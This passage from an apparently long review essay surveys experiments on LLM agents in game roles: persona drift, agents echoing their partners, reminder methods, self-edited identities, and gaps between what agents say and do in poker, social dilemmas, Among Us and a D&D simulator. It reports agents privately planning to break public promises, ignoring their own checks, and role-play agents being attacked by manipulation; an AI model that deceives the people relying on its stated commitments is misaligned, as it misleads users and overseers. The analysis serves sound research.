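If the model fills in the fields in this order, it names its own role just before it writes the line, so the reminder is recent however long the conversation has become. This could help whether echoing happens because the prompt's influence fades as the conversation grows or because the model confuses who is speaking. The remedy's success therefore doesn't show which is the cause. A useful control would be a first field of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the weather.

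With structured responses, echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The 70% at the top of the original range is not a fair baseline for this result, because it came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shekkizhar and colleagues could not include the Gemini models, which failed when they had to combine functions with structured output. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 already had rates of 13% or less, so most of the improvement must have come from models such as GPT-4o, whose rate had averaged about a third across the three businesses.

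The team also tried a cruder reminder, which backfired. Every few turns, their program added a statement of identity to the agent's own last message in the history. One customer agent, which was already talking like a hotel clerk, then ended its next reply with that statement's heading and the words "You are a customer agent." In a game, the other characters would have heard this, so the reminder would have caused the meta-commentary it was meant to prevent.

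### Relabelling the history

Luo and Laban's fix relabels the conversation history from each agent's point of view. They tested it on three models in all nine pairings, with one agent playing a client with a problem and the other responding. The table gives the share of conversations in which human annotators found echoing before the fix, based on samples of 50 conversations per pairing.

| Client's model | Partner: GPT-4o-mini | Partner: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Partner: Qwen-Plus |
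|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

After the change, all nine rates fell to zero. Both the client's model and its partner mattered a great deal. Qwen-Plus echoed more than three times as often with DeepSeek-V3.2 as with GPT-4o-mini, so testing it with only one partner would have been misleading.

An LLM judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations, all of them false alarms according to the annotators. For DeepSeek-V3.2 paired with GPT-4o-mini, the echoing rate rose from 4% to 7% according to the judge but fell from 12% to zero according to the annotators. Anyone relying on the judge alone would have concluded that the fix had made this pairing worse. The zeros are also uncertain, because Luo and Laban say in one place that the annotators checked every relabelled conversation and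 in another that they checked only those the judge had flagged. If they checked only the flagged ones, they would have missed any echoing that the judge missed.

Luo and Laban measured persona drift separately. At intervals, they asked a copy of the client three questions, about its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it, without adding the answers to the conversation. They then compared each answer with the one the client had given before the conversation began:

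drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(A_t))

Here A₀ is the first answer, A_t is the answer at turn t, and E is a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a drift of zero means the answer has kept its meaning.

Relabelling reduced drift much less than it reduced echoing. The largest effect was on GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress, at three quarters of a standard deviation. DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about motivation showed no reliable change. Measuring drift through models' answers may also miss much of it, since models can often describe a persona correctly after they have stopped behaving like it.

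### Reminders

Leins and colleagues measured behaviour directly, using agents that played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations with four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6), all much newer than those in the echoing study. After every four turns, four LLM judges that had not seen the persona rated the student's latest messages for 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

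Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student barely showed the condition that defined it. Some agents received three reminders on a fixed schedule, while others received one whenever their score had moved more than about four points from its value after turn 4.

| Reminder | Timing | Final score (from 26–27 at the start) | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
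| Whole persona repeated | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona repeated | When the score moved | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences telling the agent to remember its persona | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences telling the agent to remember its persona | When the score moved | 10.6 | 27% |
| New instruction about specific behaviours | When the score moved | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding agents of their roles when a monitor detected drift had no consistent advantage over reminding them on a fixed schedule. A monitor can react only after the character has drifted, and in this experiment it triggered at least as many reminders as the schedule did. The effect of a reminder wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score barely changed across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one.

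The content of the reminder mattered more. For the last row of the table, another model wrote the reminder. It compared each symptom's current rating with its rating after turn 4 and wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. A harness could do the same for the guard. If the guard has politely thanked the last two merchants, "be short with the next one" is probably a more useful reminder than the whole persona prompt.

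The 87%, however, describes only the decline after turn 8, because no reminder could take effect earlier, and by then the scores had already dropped by roughly five to eight points. The model that wrote the instructions also saw the ratings on the same 18 symptoms that Leins and colleagues used to measure success, so it was in effect guiding the agent toward better scores on those symptoms. Other parts of the persona, which nobody rated, may have drifted as before.

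Unlike the Salesforce team's identity statements, these reminders did not leak into the conversation. Leins and colleagues put each reminder in a separate message, hid it from the partner and removed it after one reply. Because the reminder never appeared as the agent's own writing, the agent was less likely to imitate it.

### Where long conversations end up

In the debates that Ko and Geiping ran, one agent supported a proposal such as free college and the other opposed it. To see how much each model moved its partner, they converted the last message of every debate into a point in a space of meanings. For model A debating model B, they then calculated

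α = (m − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

where a and b are the end points of the two models when each debates itself, and m is where A ends up when it debates B. If α is 0, A has not moved towards B at all. If it is 1, A has moved the whole way.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average α of 0.27. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67, but the published list pairs it only with GPT-4o mini, so this is weak evidence that it is easily led. On average, two models ended up 24% closer together after debating each other than after debating themselves. They also moved in directions unrelated to their partner, so the conversations did more than blend two styles.

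Ko and Geiping also asked each agent after every turn how far it agreed with the proposal. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended towards the middle whichever side they were on, and some GPT models that began as opponents came to support the proposal. Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position throughout. Debaters can change their minds, so a softer position is weak evidence that an agent has broken its role. Similarly, if a guard slowly comes to share the merchant's view of the captain's order, the agent may have dropped the role, or the character may have been persuaded.

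Another result is more worrying for games. When Ko and Geiping removed the two sides and just asked the models to discuss the topic, each model still moved towards a style of its own. If that style is stronger than a short role description, a guard and a merchant played by the same model may gradually sound more alike, even if neither says anything openly out of character.

### Characters that rewrite themselves

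*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) has the setting closest to a game. Twenty-five characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, live in a desert where they die if they run out of water. On each tick, a character picks one of eight actions, including move, trade, talk and attack. Its identity is stored in two files that list its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The first file never changes. The second starts as a copy, and the character may edit it once it has gathered enough important memories. The program saves the second file at fixed intervals so the record doesn't depend on when a character decides to reflect.

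Across nine runs of up to 300 ticks, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. Drusa, a ruthless cult leader, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." Hale, a water trader who is allergic to charity according to his profile, completed no trades in one run but revised his identity five times, and by the end described himself as capable of self-deception.

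This could be good character development, or it could reflect Claude's own manner, since a cult leader who worries about being honest with herself sounds rather like a conscientious assistant. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group without personas and used only one model. The prompt also showed each character its old and new profiles side by side, which may have suggested that it ought to have changed. Ng and colleagues raise both points.

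Characters also rarely revised their identities. A second experiment, which ran for 40 ticks, tested three thresholds for how much a character had to remember before it could reflect. Only eight of 75 characters changed their identity, five at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. Many characters in the longer runs died of thirst before they could reflect. In one set of three runs, only three of the 75 characters survived.

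The edits were also easy to misread as moral improvement. In one run, the ruthless characters gained a net total of nine boundaries. Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases, sorted the rest by content, and found that only one of the nine was a new constraint that protected other people.

### Slow drift or sudden breaks

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on how agents fail to keep their roles. The table lists what each one found and whether the agents had anything to act on besides the conversation.

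| Experiment | What changed | When | Actions outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Agent speaks as its partner | At one message, often near the end of the deal | Searching stock, storing offers, making bookings |
| Luo and Laban | Agent speaks as its partner; answers about the persona shift | Drift builds up over the turns | None |
| Leins and colleagues | Symptoms disappear | Steeply at first, then gradually | None |
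| Ko and Geiping | Style and opinion move | Gradually over 20 turns | None |
| Ng and colleagues | The written identity | In steps, when a character reflects | Eight actions in a shared world |

Part of the disagreement comes from how each team measured the loss of roles. Leins and colleagues report averages over 200 conversations for each type of reminder. If each simulated student dropped its symptoms suddenly, but the turn varied between conversations, the average would still decline smoothly. The judge in the echoing study had the opposite bias because it had to name the first message that broke role, so a customer who gradually became more like a hotel clerk would still appear to have changed at a single point. Plots of individual conversations would settle the matter better than either method.

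The timing of failures is even harder to interpret when agents are under deliberate pressure. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026) had one model attack another that was playing a health assistant, a customer support agent or a financial adviser. They used older models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, in ten-turn conversations. Attacks that mixed several tactics, such as emotional manipulation and challenges to the agent's authority, lowered the overall score by 0.17 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with attacks that only tried to change the agent's role. Agents mostly abandoned their roles after turn 5. But the attacker favoured its easier tactics for the first three turns, so the late failures may show only that the later attacks were harder. The scores also depended on lists of phrases that counted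 as signs of breaking character, including "to be honest", which a blunt character could say while staying in role.

The distinction matters to game developers because the remedies differ. A check on each line before it reaches the other characters can catch a sudden echo. If a guard becomes a little more polite each evening, the change won't be visible in any single line, so the harness would have to compare his recent behaviour with his behaviour at the start.

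### From sales talk to a game

The sales talks resemble a game in that the agents had secrets, conflicting aims and functions that changed a record outside the conversation. But each role had its own functions, a protection that a game may lack, so a customer who talked like a hotel clerk still could not make a booking. In MicroVerse, every character had the same eight actions, so a character who took on another's role could also act on it.

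If the results carry over, the merchant is more likely to slip out of role than the guard. The merchant is asking for something, like the customer in the hotel, and might end up telling the guard, "You're all set, you may come in." The guard's authority could reduce the risk, as the doctor's may have done, though that explanation was only a guess about one setting.

Open chat is a poorer stand-in for a game. The student with ADHD received only a friend's messages, which gave fewer and fewer reasons to mention the symptoms. A guard in a game receives a new observation every turn, with a gate, a merchant and perhaps a forged pass, each a small reminder of the role. Leins and colleagues suggest something similar about conversations with a task. But a game also fills the history with function results, which might make the persona less prominent. Drift in a game could therefore be slower or faster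 than in their experiment.

None of these results shows whether an agent that slips out of role in speech also does so in its actions. The customer who sounded like a car dealer still got a discount. MicroVerse recorded every action and let characters break their own moral boundaries, so the comparison is possible in principle, but Ng and colleagues analysed only the edits to the identity files. Their analysis therefore doesn't show whether Drusa stopped hiding the will to power behind spiritual language or went on as before.

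## Experiments on whether agents do what they say

An agent's words are easiest to check against its actions in a game where every move has a fixed meaning, such as a fold in poker or a sum of money sent to a partner. The program records the move, and researchers compare it with what the agent believed, reasoned, decided or promised beforehand. An agent can do well on one comparison and badly on another. The table shows how the gate guard could fail each one when a merchant arrives with a forged pass.

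| Link | How the guard could break it |
|---|---|
| Belief to action | Asked about the seal, the agent says it is forged, yet it opens the gate |
| Reasoning to stated decision | It reasons that only people with a real pass may enter and that this pass is fake, then decides to let the merchant in |
| Stated decision to executed move | It decides to keep the gate shut, then calls open_gate |
| Public promise to move | It tells the merchant "I'll open at first light" and leaves the gate shut all morning |

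The merchant could notice only the broken promise. To study the other three links, researchers need the agent's private text, its answers to extra questions or its activations.

### Poker: from reasoning to decision to move

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured the two middle links in Texas Hold'em. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands, with copies of the same model in all four seats. The system prompt for one seat asked only for a move, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, a third assigned a persona, and the fourth supplied a decision rule.

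Agents that reasoned in writing had to finish with a line such as "DECISION: call" before submitting their move. The line and the move disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. Wang also tried to infer the decision without this line, using a parser that took the last phrase in the reasoning such as "should raise". The decision inferred this way disagreed with the move in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite.

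Nearly all of that difference came from the parser. A player weighing a hand mentions several moves, and the last is often one the player has rejected. In about half of Haiku's responses, the parser found no decision. A researcher who relied on the parser would have concluded that the agent contradicted itself in a quarter of its moves.

The low rates cover only responses that contained the decision line. Haiku wrote it 95% of the time, but DeepSeek-Reasoner did so only 62% of the time because it sometimes ended its turn too early. Poker also offers very few moves, while a guard who must choose a function and fill in its arguments has more ways to get the last step wrong.

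#### The 42% hand

To study the step from reasoning to decision, Wang ran a separate test in which the agent wrote down its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. Equity is roughly the chance of winning the hand. The pot odds are the equity at which calling breaks even:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

For example, if the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 16.7%. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five percentage points above them, and call otherwise.

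In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. At those odds, the rule required a raise with any equity above 21.7%. Haiku restated the rule correctly but decided to call, explaining that the hand had only marginal strength against several opponents. It then called, so comparing its decision with its move would not have revealed that it had broken the rule.

In this test, Haiku's decisions matched a reference strategy, based on simulated hands and a similar rule, 62% of the time. Of the 653 mismatches Wang could classify, 38% came from poor estimates of equity, 33% came from misapplied rules like the one above, and the rest were close calls. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule much less often than Haiku, in 8% of its classified errors, and misjudged its equity more often.

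Some of the misapplications may not have been mistakes in reasoning. The rule in the prompt was crude, since it required a raise with almost any hand worth a call. Haiku may have been following its own poker strategy instead, which would be a failure to obey instructions. Wang reports that 99.5% of Haiku's misapplications were too cautious and attributes this to hedging. But when the rule required a raise, any other action was more cautious, so the figure depends partly on how often the rule required one. A follow-up experiment better supports the hedging explanation. When the prompt instructed Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

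#### How the persona played

The persona seat was told to play as a "tight-aggressive" player, who enters few hands but bets strongly in them. With Haiku, its moves matched the reference 55.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the seat that received neither a persona nor a request to reason. Wang takes the small difference as a hint that the persona barely changed the agent's behaviour. (Wang's discussion puts it at less than a percentage point, which does not fit the published rates.)

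Agreement with a reference strategy is a poor measure of tight play, though, and the number of decisions suggests that the persona agents did play tightly. Over the same 200 hands, Haiku's persona seat made 265 decisions and the plain seat made 343. With every model, the persona seat made the fewest decisions of the four seats. A player who folds early has fewer decisions left to make, so these agents were probably folding marginal hands, as their persona required.

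### Acting on beliefs

The link from belief to action is harder to measure because researchers first have to find out what the agent believes. They can ask it or try to read the belief from its activations.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models play personas the way they predict people will behave. It uses the Trust Game, in which the first player receives $10 and sends some of it to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers first asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024, how traits such as age or education would affect people's behaviour. The same models then played the first player as 50 different personas. The researchers compared the predicted order, for example of age groups from most to least generous, with the order in actual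 play.

The table gives the median correlation across traits, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| What the researchers asked | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more trusting, without mentioning the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Who is more trusting, after explaining the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

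Explaining the game beforehand did not reliably improve the predictions. The individual correlations are coarse, because a trait with two values can only have a correlation of 1 or −1, and small differences between the medians mean little.

Mannekote and colleagues then wrote beliefs into the prompt. When these were the model's own earlier beliefs, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When the beliefs were slightly altered, the models mostly didn't follow them, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.30. Similarly, a game writer might write in the prompt that old soldiers in this kingdom trust strangers more than young ones do, and a small model might still play an old soldier as suspicious.

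The models also had to predict how much they would send over six rounds to a partner who always returned a fixed sum. Their errors mostly grew as they predicted further ahead. A guard who promises at dusk to do something at dawn is making the same kind of prediction, so it could break its promise without having meant to deceive anyone.

#### Beliefs read from activations

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and two somewhat newer models, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one of their games, each player repeatedly chose A or B, and the opponent picked between them with fixed probabilities that the language model had to infer. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate those probabilities from the language model's activations. In about 95% of games, playing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned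 more than the language model's own play, so the language model made poor use of information present in its activations.

The prompt for this game demanded a single letter as the answer and nothing else, which left little room to work out a best reply. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, compared moves with and without reasoning. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key and open a door in a small maze described in text. They measured the gap as

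R = maxₐ E[V(a)] − E[V(a*)]

where a* is the move the agent made and V(a) is the value, inferred from its past choices, that it places on the square where move a leads. The average E runs over the positions the agent might believe it is in, as estimated from its activations. R is zero when the agent makes the move that looks best given its own beliefs and values.

R averaged 0.47 when the researchers forced an immediate move and 0.27 after reasoning. The inferred values are unreliable, since they predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. Still, the result suggests that reasoning helps an agent act on what it knows, though not always enough. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still walked into the wall.

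They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through. When the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier. Some of what an agent writes may therefore justify a choice it has already made. That could apply to Haiku's remark about marginal strength in the poker hand, though nobody has tested it there.

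Other evidence suggests that the gap is far from universal. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that the model's action was linked to its belief about the opponent in most of the games. Against an opponent that played tit for tat (copying the other player's last move), the model had trouble forming the right belief. In almost half of those rounds, it finished its reasoning with the wrong idea of whom it was facing. When it had the right idea, it learned to cooperate.

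### Promises that agents planned to break

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied public promises in groups of five agents that played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose its move after seeing all of them. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

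Agents broke their announcements much more often in some games than in others. In the Diner's Dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering an expensive dish at the others' expense. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements there, but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone in the group makes. Claude broke none in the second game and 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or all of them lose.

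To separate planned deception from a change of mind, the researchers calculated

premeditation rate = broken announcements that already differed from the private plan / all broken announcements

In the games with the most broken announcements, this rate was above 90%, except for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it was 4.5%. GPT-5.2 usually announced what it planned to do, then did something else after reading the other announcements. This may have been sensible, since an agent has less reason to volunteer if others have already offered to.

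The harness probably made planned deception easier by showing each agent its own plan again before the final move. If a game's harness drops old reasoning, as OpenAI advises for gpt-oss, the agent would see only its public promise and might keep it by accident. The prompt also instructed agents to maximise their outcome and to write a plan and an announcement separately, which suggests that the two may differ. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation behind the move.

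Breaking an announcement did not always harm the other players, so the rate of broken announcements alone does not show how much harm was done. In a dining game, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and each earned 2.99 points per round. GPT-5.2 agents broke almost as many, but they all ordered the expensive dish and each earned 2.00 points per round.

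In mixed groups, an agent could score poorly by believing what the others announced. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last and could see every other announcement.

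#### Promises the agent never made

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers appears to contradict the finding about premeditation. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in single rounds of the same six games. The agents did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

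In that experiment, however, the researchers assigned the announcements. Each agent was told what it had supposedly announced and then chose a move. An agent that ignored the announcement and picked the option with the highest payoff would count as a liar, though its reasoning would naturally include nothing about a broken promise. The researchers argue that agents willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That is possible, but an agent might also give less weight to words it never chose. The 56.6% is therefore weak evidence of how often a game character would break its own promises.

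### Apologies and what follows them

An apology usually implies a promise to behave differently. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether language models keep that promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They tested Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round had supposedly gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed them each other's messages and then asked for their next moves.

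The table shows what happened after an agent had exploited a cooperating partner and apologised for it.

| Model | Apologising agent then cooperated | Partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Claude cooperated in only 41% of the cases where it did not apologise, so its apologies gave some indication of whether it would cooperate. Gemini and GPT-5.5 nearly always apologised after exploiting a partner, so there are almost no cases without an apology to compare. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49%) than when it did not (94%).

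In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on some of its partner's penalty. Doing so ought to make an apology more believable, and it did for GPT-5.5, which took on part of the penalty in 29 of 30 cases after exploiting its partner and cooperated every time. Claude did so in 14 of 30 cases and then cooperated in only five of those 14.

Judging from the messages, some of these mismatches seem to have been misunderstandings. The prompts called the moves Option A, which was defection, and Option B. In one trial, Claude wrote "Let's both cooperate with OptionA going forward", and both agents then chose A. Claude did what it had proposed but was wrong about what the option meant. In all 30 trials of the second experiment in which its partner had exploited it, Mistral said it wanted to rebuild cooperation, encouraged both players to choose A and then chose A itself. A checker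 that compared the word "cooperation" with the move would count 30 broken promises, but one that compared the named option with the move would count none.

Ufeoshi and colleagues list another exchange as a mismatch, but the agents may have been trying to go along with each other. One Claude agent suggested that both choose B, and its partner suggested that both choose A. Each then chose the option the other had suggested.

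### Personas against payoffs

Agents in these games are usually supposed to score well, but the characters they play may have reasons not to. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests this conflict in 53 environmental policy scenarios. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, each choosing between two options, such as polluting or producing cleanly. The researchers varied whether the agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw a full table of payoffs. All four models tested were small (Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B).

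The experiment measured how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. In 12 scenarios, the four environmentally harmful choices formed an equilibrium and the four green choices did not. With the role descriptions, the agents almost never reached an equilibrium in these scenarios, even when they could see the payoffs. Without the descriptions and with the payoffs visible, Qwen 32B reached one in 90% of runs and Qwen 7B in 65%, while Llama and Mistral never did.

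Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the personas suppressed behaviour aligned with the payoffs. But the equilibrium the payoffs favour requires all four agents to make the harmful choice, so a single activist who campaigns can prevent it. We would expect an activist to campaign even when another choice has a higher payoff. It would be stranger for an industrialist to give up pollution when polluting is seven times as profitable, as it is in one scenario. Either choice prevents the equilibrium, so the equilibrium rate doesn't show which one occurred.

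In the other 41 scenarios, the green choices were the equilibrium. Without role descriptions or visible payoffs, Qwen 32B reached an equilibrium in 96.1% of runs, but the rate fell to 16.6% when the researchers showed it the payoffs. An agent that used the table to maximise its payoff should have done well in both sets of scenarios. Qwen may have taken the instruction to act strategically as a cue to act selfishly, regardless of the payoffs.

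For a game character, ignoring the payoffs can be good role-play. A guard who earns a coin for every merchant admitted should still turn away those without a pass, but a score based on coins would count this as a mistake. The wording of the persona also affects the outcome. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions of the role descriptions, the same scenario produced more than two different outcomes on average.

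### Lies that belong to the role

Some roles require lying. In *Among Us*, a few players are secretly impostors who kill the crewmates, while the crewmates complete tasks and try to identify the impostors. After someone finds a body, the players meet and vote on whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version with Llama 3.2 playing every role.

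In one of their examples of a false statement, an impostor who has killed somebody in Electrical says, "I was in Medbay the whole time". The game state contradicts this, but the lie is correct play, since an impostor who confessed would be failing at the role. The same lie from a crewmate with nothing to hide would probably be an error, because it would mislead the crewmate's own side. The words and the game state can be identical in both cases, so a checker needs the speaker's role to distinguish them.

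The impostors seldom lied this openly. Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini to label the dialogue. Of the lines it labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation (vague or noncommittal talk) and only 2.2% were false statements. About 98% of all lines were directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room. Impostors made slightly more factual claims, including denials, than crewmates did, but these were under 2% of what they said. Milkowski and Weninger think that training for truthfulness pushes models towards vagueness.

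The label "equivocation" may cover much harmless talk. It was the most common deception label for crewmates as well as impostors, and a crewmate who says "I didn't really see what happened" may be telling the truth. Equivocation was also more frequent in games with more ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. But every ejection requires another meeting, so those games also contained more talk of every kind. No form of deception reliably predicted who won.

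### Errors, strategy and measurement

A mismatch between what an agent says and does is most clearly an error when it serves no purpose the agent has stated or been given. Examples include walking into a wall the agent has just reported and calling mutual defection "cooperation". Haiku's call with 42% equity is also a clear error if the task was to follow the rule, though a player free to use its own judgment could defend it.

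A broken promise looks strategic when the agent had already planned in private to break it and its role or the payoffs gave it a reason to. Most of the broken announcements in *When Agents Lie* meet both conditions, as does the impostor's alibi. It is harder to classify cases where an agent changes course after hearing the others, as GPT-5.2 did in the Volunteer's Dilemma. This could be a reasonable reaction or a lack of commitment. A persona might make it possible to tell which, since an agent playing a guard known for keeping promises should keep this one too.

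Other mismatches come mainly from the method. Most of the disagreement reported in the poker experiment came from the parser. Where announcements were assigned, agents that may have only ignored a line in the prompt were counted as breaking a promise. In the persona experiment, the same choice counts as a failure for an agent told to maximise its payoff and a success for one told to be an activist, so the verdict depends on what the designer wanted.

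When the gate guard's words and actions differ, these results suggest that the cause is more likely to be an earlier step than a slip between its decision and its function call. If the guard decides to keep the gate shut, it will probably do so, at least when the choice is as simple as a move in poker. It is more likely to have misread the order, set it aside for a merchant who looked cold, or made a promise it already planned to break. These games accept only listed moves, so they cannot test whether an agent would narrate an act that no function performs.

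## Benchmarks that score acting and tool use together

Two benchmarks from 2025 give an agent a character to play and functions to call, let it speak freely, and score both its speech and its function calls. One simulates combat in the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons (D&D). The other is a competition to build shopkeepers and quest clerks for a fantasy video game. In both, unlike in the poker and dilemma games, an agent can describe an action without calling a function to perform it.

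### A D&D fight played through functions

*Setting the DC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which language models can play every role. One agent is the Dungeon Master, who referees and controls the monsters, and others play four heroes. The team includes Ammanabrolu, who had worked on the quests in LIGHT, and Zhu, who had worked on the *Labyrinth* game master.

The Dungeon Master's agent can't simply write that a goblin's arrow hits the paladin. It has to call functions that work out whether it does. ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice* gives the order of the calls, which for a goblin archer would go roughly like this:

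1. Query the game state, for example to find out where the heroes stand.
2. Move the goblin, if it needs a better position.
3. Check whether anything blocks the shot.
4. Roll the dice for the attack.
5. Apply the damage, allowing for any resistance the target has.
6. Check temporary conditions, such as poison.
7. Reset the resources that renew each turn, then output a marker that ends the turn.

A hero's agent also checks the situation and which actions are valid, and it can send tactical messages to teammates. But it only proposes a move, which the Dungeon Master's agent then executes. If a paladin announces a charge but doesn't move, either agent could be at fault.

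According to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?*, the researchers took three fights from a published adventure, *Lost Mine of Phandelver*. Each scenario combined one fight with a party of four heroes at low, medium or high power. There were 27 scenarios, which is consistent with a choice of three parties. Each scenario lasted 10 turns. The maps had hills and obstacles, and fixed random seeds gave every model the same conditions.

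#### Six scores

Zeng and colleagues scored the transcripts and the record of function calls in six ways. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Score | What it asks | How a goblin's turn could lose points |
|---|---|---|
| Function usage | Did the agent call the right functions? | It shoots without checking for a wall |
| Parameter fidelity | Were the arguments right? | It names a target the game doesn't recognise |
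| Acting quality | Did the characters stay in role? | The goblin talks like a rulebook |
| Tactical optimality | Were the combat choices sensible? | It runs past a wounded hero to attack a healthy one |
| State tracking | Did the agent remember what was going on? | It shoots at a hero who has already fallen |
| Function efficiency | Did it avoid redundant queries? | It looks up the same hero's health three times |

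The acting score used only the narration and speech the models wrote. An LLM judge assessed this text for what Petrova (2026) calls persona density and trait diversity in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*. Density is roughly how much of the speech sounds like the character, and diversity is how many distinct voices the model maintains. ScienceBlog reports that the automated scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

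Trait diversity is measured across the whole cast, so it rises when the bard sounds unlike the paladin. But if it counts distinct traits in a scenario, it would also rise when the same paladin is solemn in the first round and flippant in the third. A high correlation with human ratings doesn't rule this out, because the raters may also have been counting distinct traits.

#### What the models did

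Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku led on most scores, GPT-4o was close behind, and DeepSeek-V3 trailed. The team also tried an open model with 120 billion parameters, but it mixed up the characters' identities and never produced a valid episode.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote short lines such as "I dart left" and reused a few voices. Claude changed its vocabulary to suit the character, so that a paladin talked of valour and a bard made jokes, though it did not stay in character in every sentence. *Scientists Forced AI Language Models To Play Dungeons & Dragons* (Felton, 2026) quotes the paper as saying that GPT-4o "mixes vivid stage directions with more tactical or meta phrasing". The paper rates GPT-4o's persona density as middling.

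The most revealing mistakes came right after a check. Some agents asked whether an attack was valid, were told it wasn't, and attacked anyway. Others looked up an enemy's hit points, learned that it was dead, and didn't switch to a living one. The maze agent made a similar mistake when it reported a wall and then walked into it. One possible cause is that attacks usually follow checks in the transcript, and the model continues this pattern regardless of the check's result.

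Most of the six scores might not reflect this mistake, because the agent called the right functions with the right arguments and may have voiced its goblin well. Only the scores for state tracking and tactics would clearly drop, which is a good reason not to combine all six into one number.

Claude made errors about the game state in 1% of its actions and DeepSeek-V3 in 4.3%. Petrova notes that errors about health and position became more common as the history grew. The fights lasted only 10 turns, so a full campaign would have given these models far more time to make such errors.

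#### The paladin's speech

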